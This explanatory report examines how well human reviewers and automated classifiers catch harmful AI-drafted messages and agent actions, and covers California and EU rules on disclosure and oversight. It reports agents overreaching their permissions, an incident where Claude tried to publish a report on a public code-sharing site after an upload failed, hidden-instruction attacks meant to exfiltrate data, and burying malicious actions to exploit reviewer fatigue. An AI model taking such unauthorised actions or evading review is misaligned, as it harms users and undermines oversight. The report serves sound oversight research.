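The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest, because in both a model identified most of the bad actions and people let many of them through. In Yan's model-review group, the software referred all seven overreach actions to participants for approval, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. Participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the software had blocked all ten actions instead, it would have stopped all of the overreach but also three necessary actions. Yan used only seven overreach actions and a single set of model decisions, so this is not evidence that software would do as well with real requests.

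### Can asking more often make review less safe?

If attention runs out, every unnecessary request uses up some of what the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. A reviewer starts the day fully reliable and remains so up to a capacity of *C* items. After that, the chance of catching a harmful item falls by two percentage points with each further item until it reaches 20%. For the *n*th item reviewed:

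reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every harmful item among the first 25, 60% of those at position 45, and 20% of those from position 65 onwards.

In an invented example, an organisation has 100 drafts, 10 of them harmful. A classifier ranks the drafts by risk, and the organisation decides how many of the riskiest to show a reviewer and sends the rest unreviewed. The ranking is good but imperfect, so the top 10 drafts include four harmful ones and the top 40 include nine. The harmful drafts are spread evenly through the set the reviewer reads.

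| Drafts reviewed | Harmful drafts among them | Caught on average | Harmful messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Reviewing only 10 of the 100 drafts leaves too many harmful ones unread. Reviewing all 100 exhausts the reviewer, who then approves bad drafts late in the queue. Reviewing 40 gives the best result, although one harmful draft still goes out unreviewed.

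Turan ran a larger simulation with 125 hand-labelled agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked about every action. Asking about 64% of actions worked best, but 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, burying one malicious action among 50 harmless ones raised its chance of approval from zero to 40% when the system asked about most routine actions.

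These findings follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan makes clear, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. Anthropic's results suggest a quite different curve, in which reviewers start with a catch rate of about 17%, not 100%. If the reviewer in the example catches 17% of harmful drafts among the first 50 and 5% afterwards, then reviewing 40 drafts lets 8.5 harmful messages through and reviewing all 100 lets 8.9 through. Asking less often is still slightly better, but the reviewer catches few harmful drafts either way, so fatigue matters most for reviewers who would do well when fresh.

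The advantage also depends on ranking the drafts accurately by risk. If the organisation picked the 40 drafts at random, they would contain only about four harmful ones, and 6.2 harmful messages would go out, more than when the reviewer read everything. An organisation that can't tell which drafts are risky therefore has no safety reason to skip any of them. This probably applies to manipulation, since language models have so far been unreliable at recognising it.

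### How can an organisation recognise a rubber stamp?

An approval rate is not enough, but three kinds of evidence are more telling.

One sign of a rubber stamp is approval faster than anyone could read. GPT-4's drafts for the simulated cancer patients averaged 169 words, which take about 42 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who opens such a draft and sends it unchanged eight seconds later has not read it properly. A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the draft, because it can sit open for ten minutes while they are on the phone. A quick rejection may also be sound if the first line names the wrong patient. Short items need less time. Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds per action when they approved each one, and still blocked most of the overreach.

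Once people have had time to read, taking longer doesn't always improve their decisions. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers whose screen explained how the agent's steps fitted together decided faster than those who saw a plain log (33.2 seconds against 38.6) and were at least as accurate. A sensible threshold for review time would depend on the length of the draft, and it should apply only to approvals.

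Another sign is that reviewers miss test items. An organisation can slip a harmful draft into the queue and intercept it before it reaches anyone, much as Anthropic replaced the text of a prompt. The draft should include some faults that any reader would notice, such as being addressed to the wrong person. A reviewer who approves it unchanged probably didn't read it. One who corrects the name but leaves in an invented deadline did read it, but needed better information or a clearer idea of what to look for.

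A few test items aren't enough to tell whether an individual reviewer is rubber-stamping. A reviewer who misses five out of five could still have a true catch rate of up to about 45%, using a 95% confidence limit. After 20 misses out of 20, the upper limit is about 14%. Test results are therefore more useful for assessing a whole team, unless one person repeatedly misses something blatant.

The most direct sign is that approval doesn't depend on the quality of the draft. To measure this, independent experts judge a sample of items, and the organisation compares how often reviewers approved the sound ones and the harmful ones. A pure rubber stamp would produce no gap at all. Two of the experiments provide the figures:

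| Study and type of approval | Sound items approved | Harmful items approved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving each action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 54 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 37 |
| Hossain and colleagues, explained steps | 85.8% | 24.2% | 62 |

"Harmful" here means overreach in Yan's study and unsafe requests in the other study. All three groups were clearly responding to what they saw. Even the volunteers who approved more than half of the unsafe requests were poor reviewers rather than rubber stamps. Anthropic did not publish how often its testers rejected harmless prompts, so the same comparison isn't possible for them.

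Like the catch rate, this gap has to be measured separately for each kind of harm. If Priya sends 95% of the replies that play on the customer's guilt and 95% of those that don't, her approval is a rubber stamp for manipulation, no matter how many wrong prices she corrects.

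## Which changes to the review make it catch more?

An organisation whose reviewers miss too much can change what the reviewers see, make them think before they approve, or add another check. Researchers have tried several such changes, though seldom on AI-drafted messages. They mostly measured factual errors, omissions and unsafe actions. One large experiment looked at offensive replies, but none of the studies measured how much manipulation reviewers removed.

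### Does marking doubtful passages help?

The simplest aid shows reviewers where to look. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which business researchers at Accenture, a consulting firm, had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT text as they liked. Some saw possible falsehoods highlighted in orange and, below the text, a blue list of points from the prompt that the output omitted. Others also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and trusted sources.

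| Highlighting | Omissions caught | Extra time, first and second summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and correct text | 48% | 43% and 61% |

*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) found that highlighting cut missed errors by about 24% in the first summary and 9% in the second. Detection of omissions improved far more, probably because the blue list supplied something that the text could not show. Marking the correct text as well took a lot of time and brought no visible benefit. The experiment had 140 participants, so the gap between 54% and 48% may well be chance.

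These results come from good highlighting that people helped produce. An automated checker would make more mistakes, especially with omissions, which the models tested by Fox and colleagues often missed. The blue list also covered only points from the prompt, but the most dangerous omission in a reply to a patient may be something that nobody put in the prompt.

Reviewers could also come to treat unmarked text as safe. The researchers left some errors unmarked to test people's attention, but the published account gives no separate catch rate for them. All three groups answered similarly when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. Gosline, who led the work at MIT, interprets this as overconfidence (Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). The final summaries were still 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so highlighting did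 not remove anchoring.

For patient messages, the evidence comes from doctors' own accounts. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors could tell a model how to change its draft answer to a patient. The model failed to follow their instructions exactly in five instances, and the doctors said that highlighting the changes helped them catch mistakes quickly. This kind of marking is easier to get right because the software only has to compare two versions, not judge which is correct.

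### Should reviewers think before they see the draft?

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people reason before they can accept a machine's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to, for example, make their own choice or wait.

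| When the AI was wrong | Followed its advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

Making people think first reduced the loss in performance from bad advice by a little under half. Across all the meals, however, people with and without this step did about equally well (57% and 56%), perhaps because those who had to think first also rejected some good advice. Those people also found the system more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate such steps but most consumers to abandon tools that require them.

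For messages, the equivalent is for reviewers to write their own reply before seeing the draft. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested this on AI-drafted answers to staff questions about topics like maternity leave. Thirty-four IBM employees each edited eight answers, four of them false, while able to see the relevant company document. One group wrote their own answer first, another had to read the document first, and a third saw highlighting on the document's sentences that resembled the AI's answer. Everyone edited half their answers without the extra step or highlighting.

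None of these steps significantly reduced the harm from false drafts. Final answers averaged 5.77 out of 6 for quality when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was false. There may have been little room for improvement, because participants used any part of a false draft only 13% of the time. Half the drafts were false, the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong, and the correct information was on the screen. With about 11 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

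It did reveal an unexpected way for review to fail. Reviewers who have their own answer to compare with the draft can still combine the two or abandon the better one. Asked about a hotel for personal travel, the AI wrongly said that the employee could use the corporate credit card. One participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule, which was to use a personal card. Another participant first wrote that they didn't have the information to answer a question about retirement benefits, then replaced this with a version of the AI's false answer.

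People seem to stick to their own judgement more when they don't have to merge two texts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so wrong ratings influenced them only slightly more than correct ones. But they caught only 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest.

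A quicker form of forcing is to ask reviewers questions about the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Before reviewing, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and others got no questions.

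Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question worked best. People who answered it accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than people who were asked no questions. Asking both questions didn't help either. After adjustment for differences between participants, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, but those who answered it accepted the most faulty drafts, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between these designs.

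Writing a full reply before seeing the AI's draft also removes most of the reason to have the draft. The reviewer could more quickly record a one-line decision, such as "needs to be seen today" or "no refund", before opening the draft. This would give them something to compare the draft with, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on messages.

### What does a pause before sending do?

Twitter tried interrupting people just before they posted an offensive reply. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports on a six-week test with 219,052 users. When a classifier judged a reply offensive, half the users saw a message asking whether they wanted to review it. They could then send, edit or delete it. The users had written these replies themselves. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

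Users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Only 37% of the revisions made the reply less offensive. Others changed nothing of substance or replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks, and 3% made the reply worse. Altogether, users cancelled or toned down about 17% of the replies that triggered the prompt.

The group that saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies overall, and its total number of replies didn't fall. The prompt seems to have had some lasting effect, because 12.9% fewer people in that group went on to write a fifth offensive reply. But users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and fewer each time after that. Most people in the experiment saw it once in six weeks, whereas a reviewer might see a similar warning several times a day.

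A reviewer might change more of a model's draft than an angry person would change of their own, because the reviewer is less attached to the wording. But the Twitter prompt had two advantages that a warning about AI drafts may lack. Its classifier was accurate, with independent annotators agreeing that 95% of a sample of flagged replies were toxic. People also knew what they had meant in their own replies, so they needed only a moment to reconsider. If Priya, the customer support worker in the invented cancellation example, has no price list, pausing won't help her find out whether the midnight deadline is real.

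### Showing the reviewer what the message would do

Better information can help reviewers in cases where a pause can't. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screen that explained how an agent's steps fitted together led to the fewest unsafe approvals. It quoted the user's original restriction word for word and showed the exact file and recipient. It also had a short statement of the steps' combined effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the records behind that statement.

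Most of the improvement over a short description came from giving reviewers the facts, which a plain log also did. After adjustment, the clearer screen reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval was from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whichever screen they used. They also became slightly stricter with harmless requests.

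This study looked at agents' actions, some of which sent messages, and half the requests were unsafe. The same idea would suit Priya's reply to the customer who wants to cancel. The software could display a note beside the draft: "This reply tells the customer that the £6 price ends at midnight. The price list has no end date." She could check the deadline in seconds. The sentence about the disappointed coach would be harder to flag, because no record contradicts it. A wrong summary could also mislead her, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately false summaries.

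The evidence for asking reviewers less often is weaker. The attention-capacity model predicts that fewer requests would leave reviewers more alert, but Yan's participants blocked no more overreach when a model cut the number of requests by almost half. That session was too short to tire anyone, so the result is little evidence of how fewer requests would affect a reviewer with a hundred drafts to read.

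### Planting harmful drafts on purpose

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that many airports use to counter the tendency to miss rare targets. The software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener learns straight away whether they spotted the fake threat, and the airport can measure performance.

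According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets help mainly because people come to expect that kind of target more often. Immediate feedback helps further, probably by making people more motivated or vigilant. The paper also cites research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging.

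An organisation could plant harmful drafts among the real ones so that reviewers see them more often. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are harmful and it plants 40 more, about one draft in 21 would be harmful, instead of one in 100. At 45 seconds each, the planted drafts would add half an hour of reading. The software would have to intercept them reliably, since a mistake would send a deliberately harmful message to a real person.

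The planted drafts should include manipulative sentences as well as wrong prices, because the drafts help reviewers catch only the kinds of problem they contain. Explaining each miss would be hard, though, because even trained annotators disagree about what counts as manipulation.

Feedback can also make people overcautious. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made observers too ready to report a target. A customer support worker who keeps hearing about false deadlines they failed to catch might start deleting real ones that customers need to know about.

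Nobody appears to have published a trial of training message reviewers with planted drafts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a backdoor in code, to measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers at AI companies. It notes that no comparable test of those reviewers has been run or made public.

### How much does an automated check add?

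*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* tested a classifier on real drafts from Stanford. The basic version checked for 59 types of error using the patient's message, the draft and some chart information. An improved version also received up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. A physician independently checked 100 of the drafts.

The basic version caught 29% of the specific errors the physician found, and the improved version caught 58%. But judged by the physician's labels, 56% of the improved version's labels were still false alarms. Reviewers would spend much of their time on problems that weren't there, and might learn to ignore the warnings. These figures also depend on one physician's judgement, which is an imperfect standard.

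Two imperfect checks can still work well together. If the first has a catch rate of *c*₁, the second has a catch rate of *c*₂, and their misses are independent:

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)

With the classifier's 58% and the one third that Biro's physicians caught, this gives about 72%. Those rates come from different errors, so the result is only an illustration. It also depends on independence, meaning that the reviewer is just as likely to catch a harmful draft that the classifier missed as one that it caught. Often this won't be true, because subtle faults are harder for both. A more general formula replaces *c*₂ with *d*, the share of the first check's misses that the second check catches:

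combined catch rate = *c*₁ + (1 − *c*₁)*d*

Suppose there are 100 harmful drafts. A classifier catches 60 of them, and a reviewer working alone would catch 70.

| Invented example | Classifier catches | Reviewer catches among the other 40 | Harmful messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| Shared blind spots | 60 | 12 | 28 |

If the reviewer and the classifier tend to miss the same messages, the reviewer would already catch 58 of the 60 that the classifier catches, so adding the classifier would raise the total only from 70 to 72.

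In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, about 100 dangerous commands would have gotten past both the tester and the classifier if their misses had been independent. The actual number was 110. The overlap in misses made little difference because the testers caught so few commands, but overlap matters more when both checks are good.

In the Stanford test, the physician found clinical reasoning errors in 54 drafts and the improved classifier found them in 36. The classifier flagged communication problems in 32 drafts and the physician in 16, although some of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier also missed violations of hospital procedures that staff know but may never have written down. These different strengths favour using both. With manipulation, the physician and the classifier could miss many more of the same drafts, since a warm, fluent appeal to guilt might look acceptable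 to either.

A classifier also needs a record of what the sender has allowed. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. But without the user's restrictions, the monitor caught only 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%. A company that wants software to stop messages that pressure departing customers should therefore give it specific rules, for example that a reply may quote a deadline only if it is on the price list.

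The order of the checks also matters. If the classifier goes first, the reviewer sees fewer harmful drafts, but those that remain are probably harder to spot. If it goes last, it can also catch errors the reviewer has added. Either way, reviewers may relax because they know there is another check. No published trial appears to have compared the two orders on AI-drafted messages.

### A second reviewer with nothing to gain

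By the same formula, two people who each independently catch a third of harmful drafts will together catch about 56%. But the same draft can mislead both in the same way, which makes their judgements less independent.

Research on mammograms shows how strong this shared influence can be. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a study of whether an AI assistant could replace one of the two radiologists who usually examine each scan. When the AI gave the wrong answer, accuracy fell from about 80% to 22% among less experienced radiologists, and from nearly 80% to 45% even among very experienced ones. Two radiologists who saw the same wrong answer would often have made the same mistake. A second reviewer of messages should therefore read the recipient's message and the relevant records before the draft, and shouldn't know whether the first reviewer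 approved it.

The most encouraging evidence on text comes from Zhou's study of dictated notes. Transcriptionists and physicians, working from different information, together cut the number of notes with a clinically significant error by 88%. The study looked at speech-recognition errors, and there seems to be no similar trial of second reviewers for AI-drafted messages.

A second reviewer can also correct for the first reviewer's bad incentive. If Priya earned a bonus for keeping customers, a colleague in the complaints department on a fixed salary would have no financial reason to keep the sentence about the coach. But if that colleague checked only for wrong prices, they would probably leave it in too.

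A second reading takes another person's time, but a company could limit it to certain messages, such as replies to people who want to cancel. Reminding the existing reviewer that they are responsible takes less time but may achieve little. Spichak describes a hiring experiment with 93 people in which emphasising responsibility for the final decision didn't help. Telling participants about the tool's error rates and biases led them to choose suitable candidates more often.

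### What changes when software approves the message?

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making an automated classifier the default in most Claude apps, in place of approval for each action. The change applies to new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Actions that the classifier labels safe go ahead without a prompt. It blocks those it labels risky, and Claude then looks for another way to do the task.

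For outgoing messages, the clearest benefit is protection against leaks. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. Anthropic also commissioned tests that used hidden instructions to try to trick an agent into harmful acts, such as sending out private data. With the classifier running, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Without it, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

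Better information can help the classifier, as it helped the human reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied examples of successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Unlike human reviewers, a classifier can use this information on every action without getting tired.

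Users may lose the only point at which anyone read the message before it was sent. Suppose someone asks an agent to chase an unpaid invoice, and it writes an email threatening legal action the next morning. A classifier aimed at destructive actions and data leaks might let the email through, because the recipient is correct, it contains no secrets, and the user did ask for a reminder. The user might have stopped it, knowing that the firm never sues over small sums or that the client has just been in hospital. The same is true of an email that exploits the client's guilt.

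We can't tell from Anthropic's published comparison which effect is larger, because its data cover only Claude Code. People may pay much closer attention to a message than to a computer command, and most of Yan's participants who approved each action stopped the unwanted public post. But if users were approving emails without reading them, the new default removes very little protection.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents before the change and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could not inspect or control. An agent could instead leave routine file operations to the classifier and still ask before writing to another person. Anthropic already recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live computer systems. Extending that advice to messages would leave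 users with fewer approvals, most of which they could judge without technical knowledge. Anthropic could test whether users read these requests in much the same way it tested commands.

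## Does a person's approval settle what recipients are told and who is responsible?

Even when a reviewer changes nothing, their approval may free an organisation from having to tell the recipient that AI drafted the message, and may make the reviewer the person to blame if the message does harm. An early public dispute over both issues involved Koko, a nonprofit whose users give each other emotional support.

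### What happened at Koko?

In October 2022, Koko let people writing replies on the chat platform Discord use OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft them. These helpers could send, edit or reject each draft. Rob Morris, a co-founder, disclosed the experiment on Twitter the following January. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes him as saying that Koko had used GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people, that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those helpers wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

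Accounts differ on how many AI-assisted messages helpers sent. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports 30,000. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, Koko offered the AI's help with 30,000 posts and helpers accepted about half the time. That would mean the AI wrote about 15,000 drafts, some of which helpers may have discarded.

Morris also wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress, and that those people were upset when they found out. Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team, who had begun to find the messages formulaic and "kind of sterile". If that is right, the experiment provides no evidence of how recipients react when they learn that AI helped to write a message. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*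 nevertheless reports that users stopped rating the messages highly once they knew.

Morris told Vice that, over time, he could tell which messages the helpers had left largely unedited. So some helpers were probably sending drafts with little or no editing, though Koko doesn't appear to have published how many.

### Had the recipients agreed to it?

Morris said that Koko had introduced users to its bot when they joined, and that each AI-assisted message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, citing New Scientist, reported that users didn't seem to have been notified up front. Both accounts could be true, because users would see the label on a reply only after they had described their problem and asked for help. Koko also promised on its Discord page to connect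 people with "real people who truly get you", so many of them would have expected a person to write the reply.

Morris also described the feature as "opt-in". The helpers decided whether to use the AI, but the person asking for help had no say in that decision and could only ignore a labelled message once it arrived.

No ethics committee reviewed the experiment. Morris argued that it would have been exempt from the usual rules on informed consent, partly because Koko collected no identifying information. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, he also pointed out that an intermediary had evaluated each response before the recipient saw it. He was using pre-send review to justify not getting formal consent from recipients. That argument depends on the review having worked, and Koko published no evidence that it did.

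None of the published accounts compares how much harmful content GPT-3's drafts contained with how much remained in the messages that helpers sent. The ratings can't replace that comparison, because someone who hints at suicide might give a high rating to a warm reply about taking one day at a time, even though the reply missed the danger. The ratings also don't fairly compare AI-assisted and unassisted messages, because helpers chose when to use the AI and may have used it for easier posts.

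Koko's reviewers were peers rather than professionals. John Torous, a psychiatrist quoted by Gizmodo, said that peer support can be very effective when people have proper training, but that users of systems like Koko don't get that training. The linguist Emily Bender asked Vice whether the company was "foisting all of the accountability onto the community members" who chose to use the AI. A volunteer who sent a harmful draft would have been the last person able to stop it, but Koko chose the model and decided how to test it.

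### When does California let review replace a notice?

Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a human. In an email or letter, the notice must appear prominently at the beginning. Neither requirement applies if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider".

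The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the requirement as existing law in August 2026. California enacted another law on AI in health care the following month, but GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) shows that the new law amended different sections.

AB 3030 defines artificial intelligence, clinics and patient information, but not reading or reviewing. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the provider to compare the draft with the patient's chart or the clinic to keep a record. A physician who reads a draft in ten seconds and one who spends five minutes on it would both seem to qualify, although a regulator might dispute the first case. The physicians in Biro's experiment often sent flawed drafts unedited. A California clinic that sent the same messages would not have to tell the patients about the AI as long as the physicians had read them.

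The reviewer must hold a licence, so even a careful receptionist's approval doesn't remove the need for the notice. The law also gives the Medical Board authority over physicians who break it, so there is an identifiable person to investigate.

AB 3030 does not limit how persuasive a message may be, and it excludes administrative matters such as billing and scheduling. If a clinic sent patients an AI-written payment reminder that used their shame about debt to pressure them, AB 3030 would not require a notice or a reviewer, though other laws might still apply.

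### What counts as review in Europe?

Human review can remove two notice requirements in the European Union's AI Act, both of which have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1), the more relevant one for messages, requires the company that provides an AI system to make sure people know when they are interacting with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this doesn't cover customer service staff who use AI to help them write. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need a notice unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the recipient's main contact.

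The Commission also warns companies not to avoid the notice just because a human could step in. An agent that emails customers by itself must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, even if an employee could have read the email first. The guidelines don't explain what "properly" means in this passage. If these rules had applied to Koko, whether recipients had to be told about the AI could have depended on how carefully each helper read the draft, which neither the recipient nor a regulator could easily find out.

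Article 50(4) covers text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI generated the text, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission defines review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and it must at least include checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving cursory approval isn't enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

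This is the clearest legal definition of review in these rules, but it doesn't apply to most messages that people review before sending. The Commission doesn't regard private professional correspondence as published, so Article 50(4) doesn't cover a doctor's reply to a patient or a company's email to a customer. It does cover a public safety warning that an official approves before it goes out.

A publisher also needs little proof of careful review. *Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), a voluntary code of practice for complying with Article 50, asks organisations to identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. They don't have to document individual reviews. This saves newspapers a great deal of paperwork, but an organisation could have a well-written policy even if its reviewers approve everything.

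Even full compliance would do little to prevent manipulation. A reviewer could check every fact in an article about vaccination and still leave in true stories selected to frighten parents. A thorough reviewer might object to the selection, since the Commission's definition refers to the substance of the text, but the only check the definition specifically requires is for accuracy.

The guidelines are also non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could set a higher or lower standard for review.

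### What does the law do about automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This bias is one of the main reasons review fails, and Article 14 is unusual in naming it.

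Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. In the British study of political writing by Röttger and colleagues, writers who had to acknowledge a warning about AI drafts were no more likely to edit them. A hospital could teach its staff what automation bias is and still give them only 30 seconds per message.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Lawmakers have set no similar requirement for AI-drafted messages.

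*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises Article 14 for placing the duty on the companies that provide AI systems, when both the design of a system and the setting in which people use it contribute to automation bias. The organisation that uses a drafting tool decides how many messages each reviewer handles and whether they can see the relevant records. A provider can display a warning, but it can't give a clinician more time to review messages. The Act does place some duties on the organisations that use high-risk systems, including assigning competent people to oversee them.

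The Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, don't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, most drafting tools probably won't count as high-risk, though one also used to decide how urgently a patient needs emergency care might.

AI companies' own policies can apply where these laws don't. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Its early GPT-3 guidelines were less specific and often asked only for a human in the loop. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review consumer-facing advice in areas such as law, health care and finance before it went out, and required the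 business to tell people about the AI. Anthropic's business customers therefore had to give notice even when a professional had reviewed the advice, whereas in California review removes the need for notice.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What counts as review | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 | In force | A licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message | None required |
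| AI Act, Article 50(1) | In force | A person properly reviews and sends the message | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | In force | A knowledgeable person examines the substance and checks the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility | The code of practice asks for a description of the process |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | People can understand, override and stop the system | No minimum catch rate |

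None of these rules requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch a particular share of harmful drafts.

### Should recipients still know about the AI?

There is a reasonable case for dropping the notice. A doctor who has read, corrected and signed a draft has adopted it as their own advice, as they might a standard letter or a colleague's wording. A notice could also do harm by leading patients to ignore good advice and, for example, delay going to hospital. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites experiments in which people considered the same content less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true.

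But this argument is much weaker if the doctor only glanced at the draft. A patient who knows that software wrote part of the reply might also notice that it ignores the swelling they mentioned, and write back. Without a notice, they may assume that the doctor considered the swelling and wasn't worried. How often patients would catch such errors is unknown, and many wouldn't have the knowledge to do so.

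A notice that mentions both the AI and the reviewer could falsely reassure people. "Dr Lee reviewed this message" might suggest that Dr Lee compared it with the patient's test results, when Dr Lee may only have read it through. A more useful notice would describe the check: "An AI drafted this reply. Dr Lee checked the dose against your record." The patient would then have some idea of what nobody checked, and would have grounds to complain about Dr Lee if the statement were false.

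Notices also have limits. The European code of practice states that its labels are meant to show where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. A person's approval doesn't correct a false identity either. When the Zurich researchers let their AI pose as a trauma counsellor, a label saying that a human had checked the comment would not have revealed the most important deception, which was that the counsellor didn't exist.

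### Can a review requirement make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) looked at 41 policies that required or recommended human oversight. He argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies nevertheless make flawed systems seem legitimate. Officials can answer concerns about an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and then adopt a system they would otherwise have had to reject.

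Suppose a hospital board is considering a tool whose drafts are dangerous 7% of the time, about the share in the oncology simulation by Chen and colleagues. Of 10,000 drafts, 700 would be dangerous. The board assumes that physicians will catch 95% of these, leaving 35. If physicians catch only a third, as they did in Biro's study, about 467 dangerous messages will go out. These figures come from different tasks and older models, so this is only an illustration. But a board might well accept 35 dangerous messages and refuse 467, and "a physician reviews every draft" would be true in both cases.

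IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the economist Johannes Walter as saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

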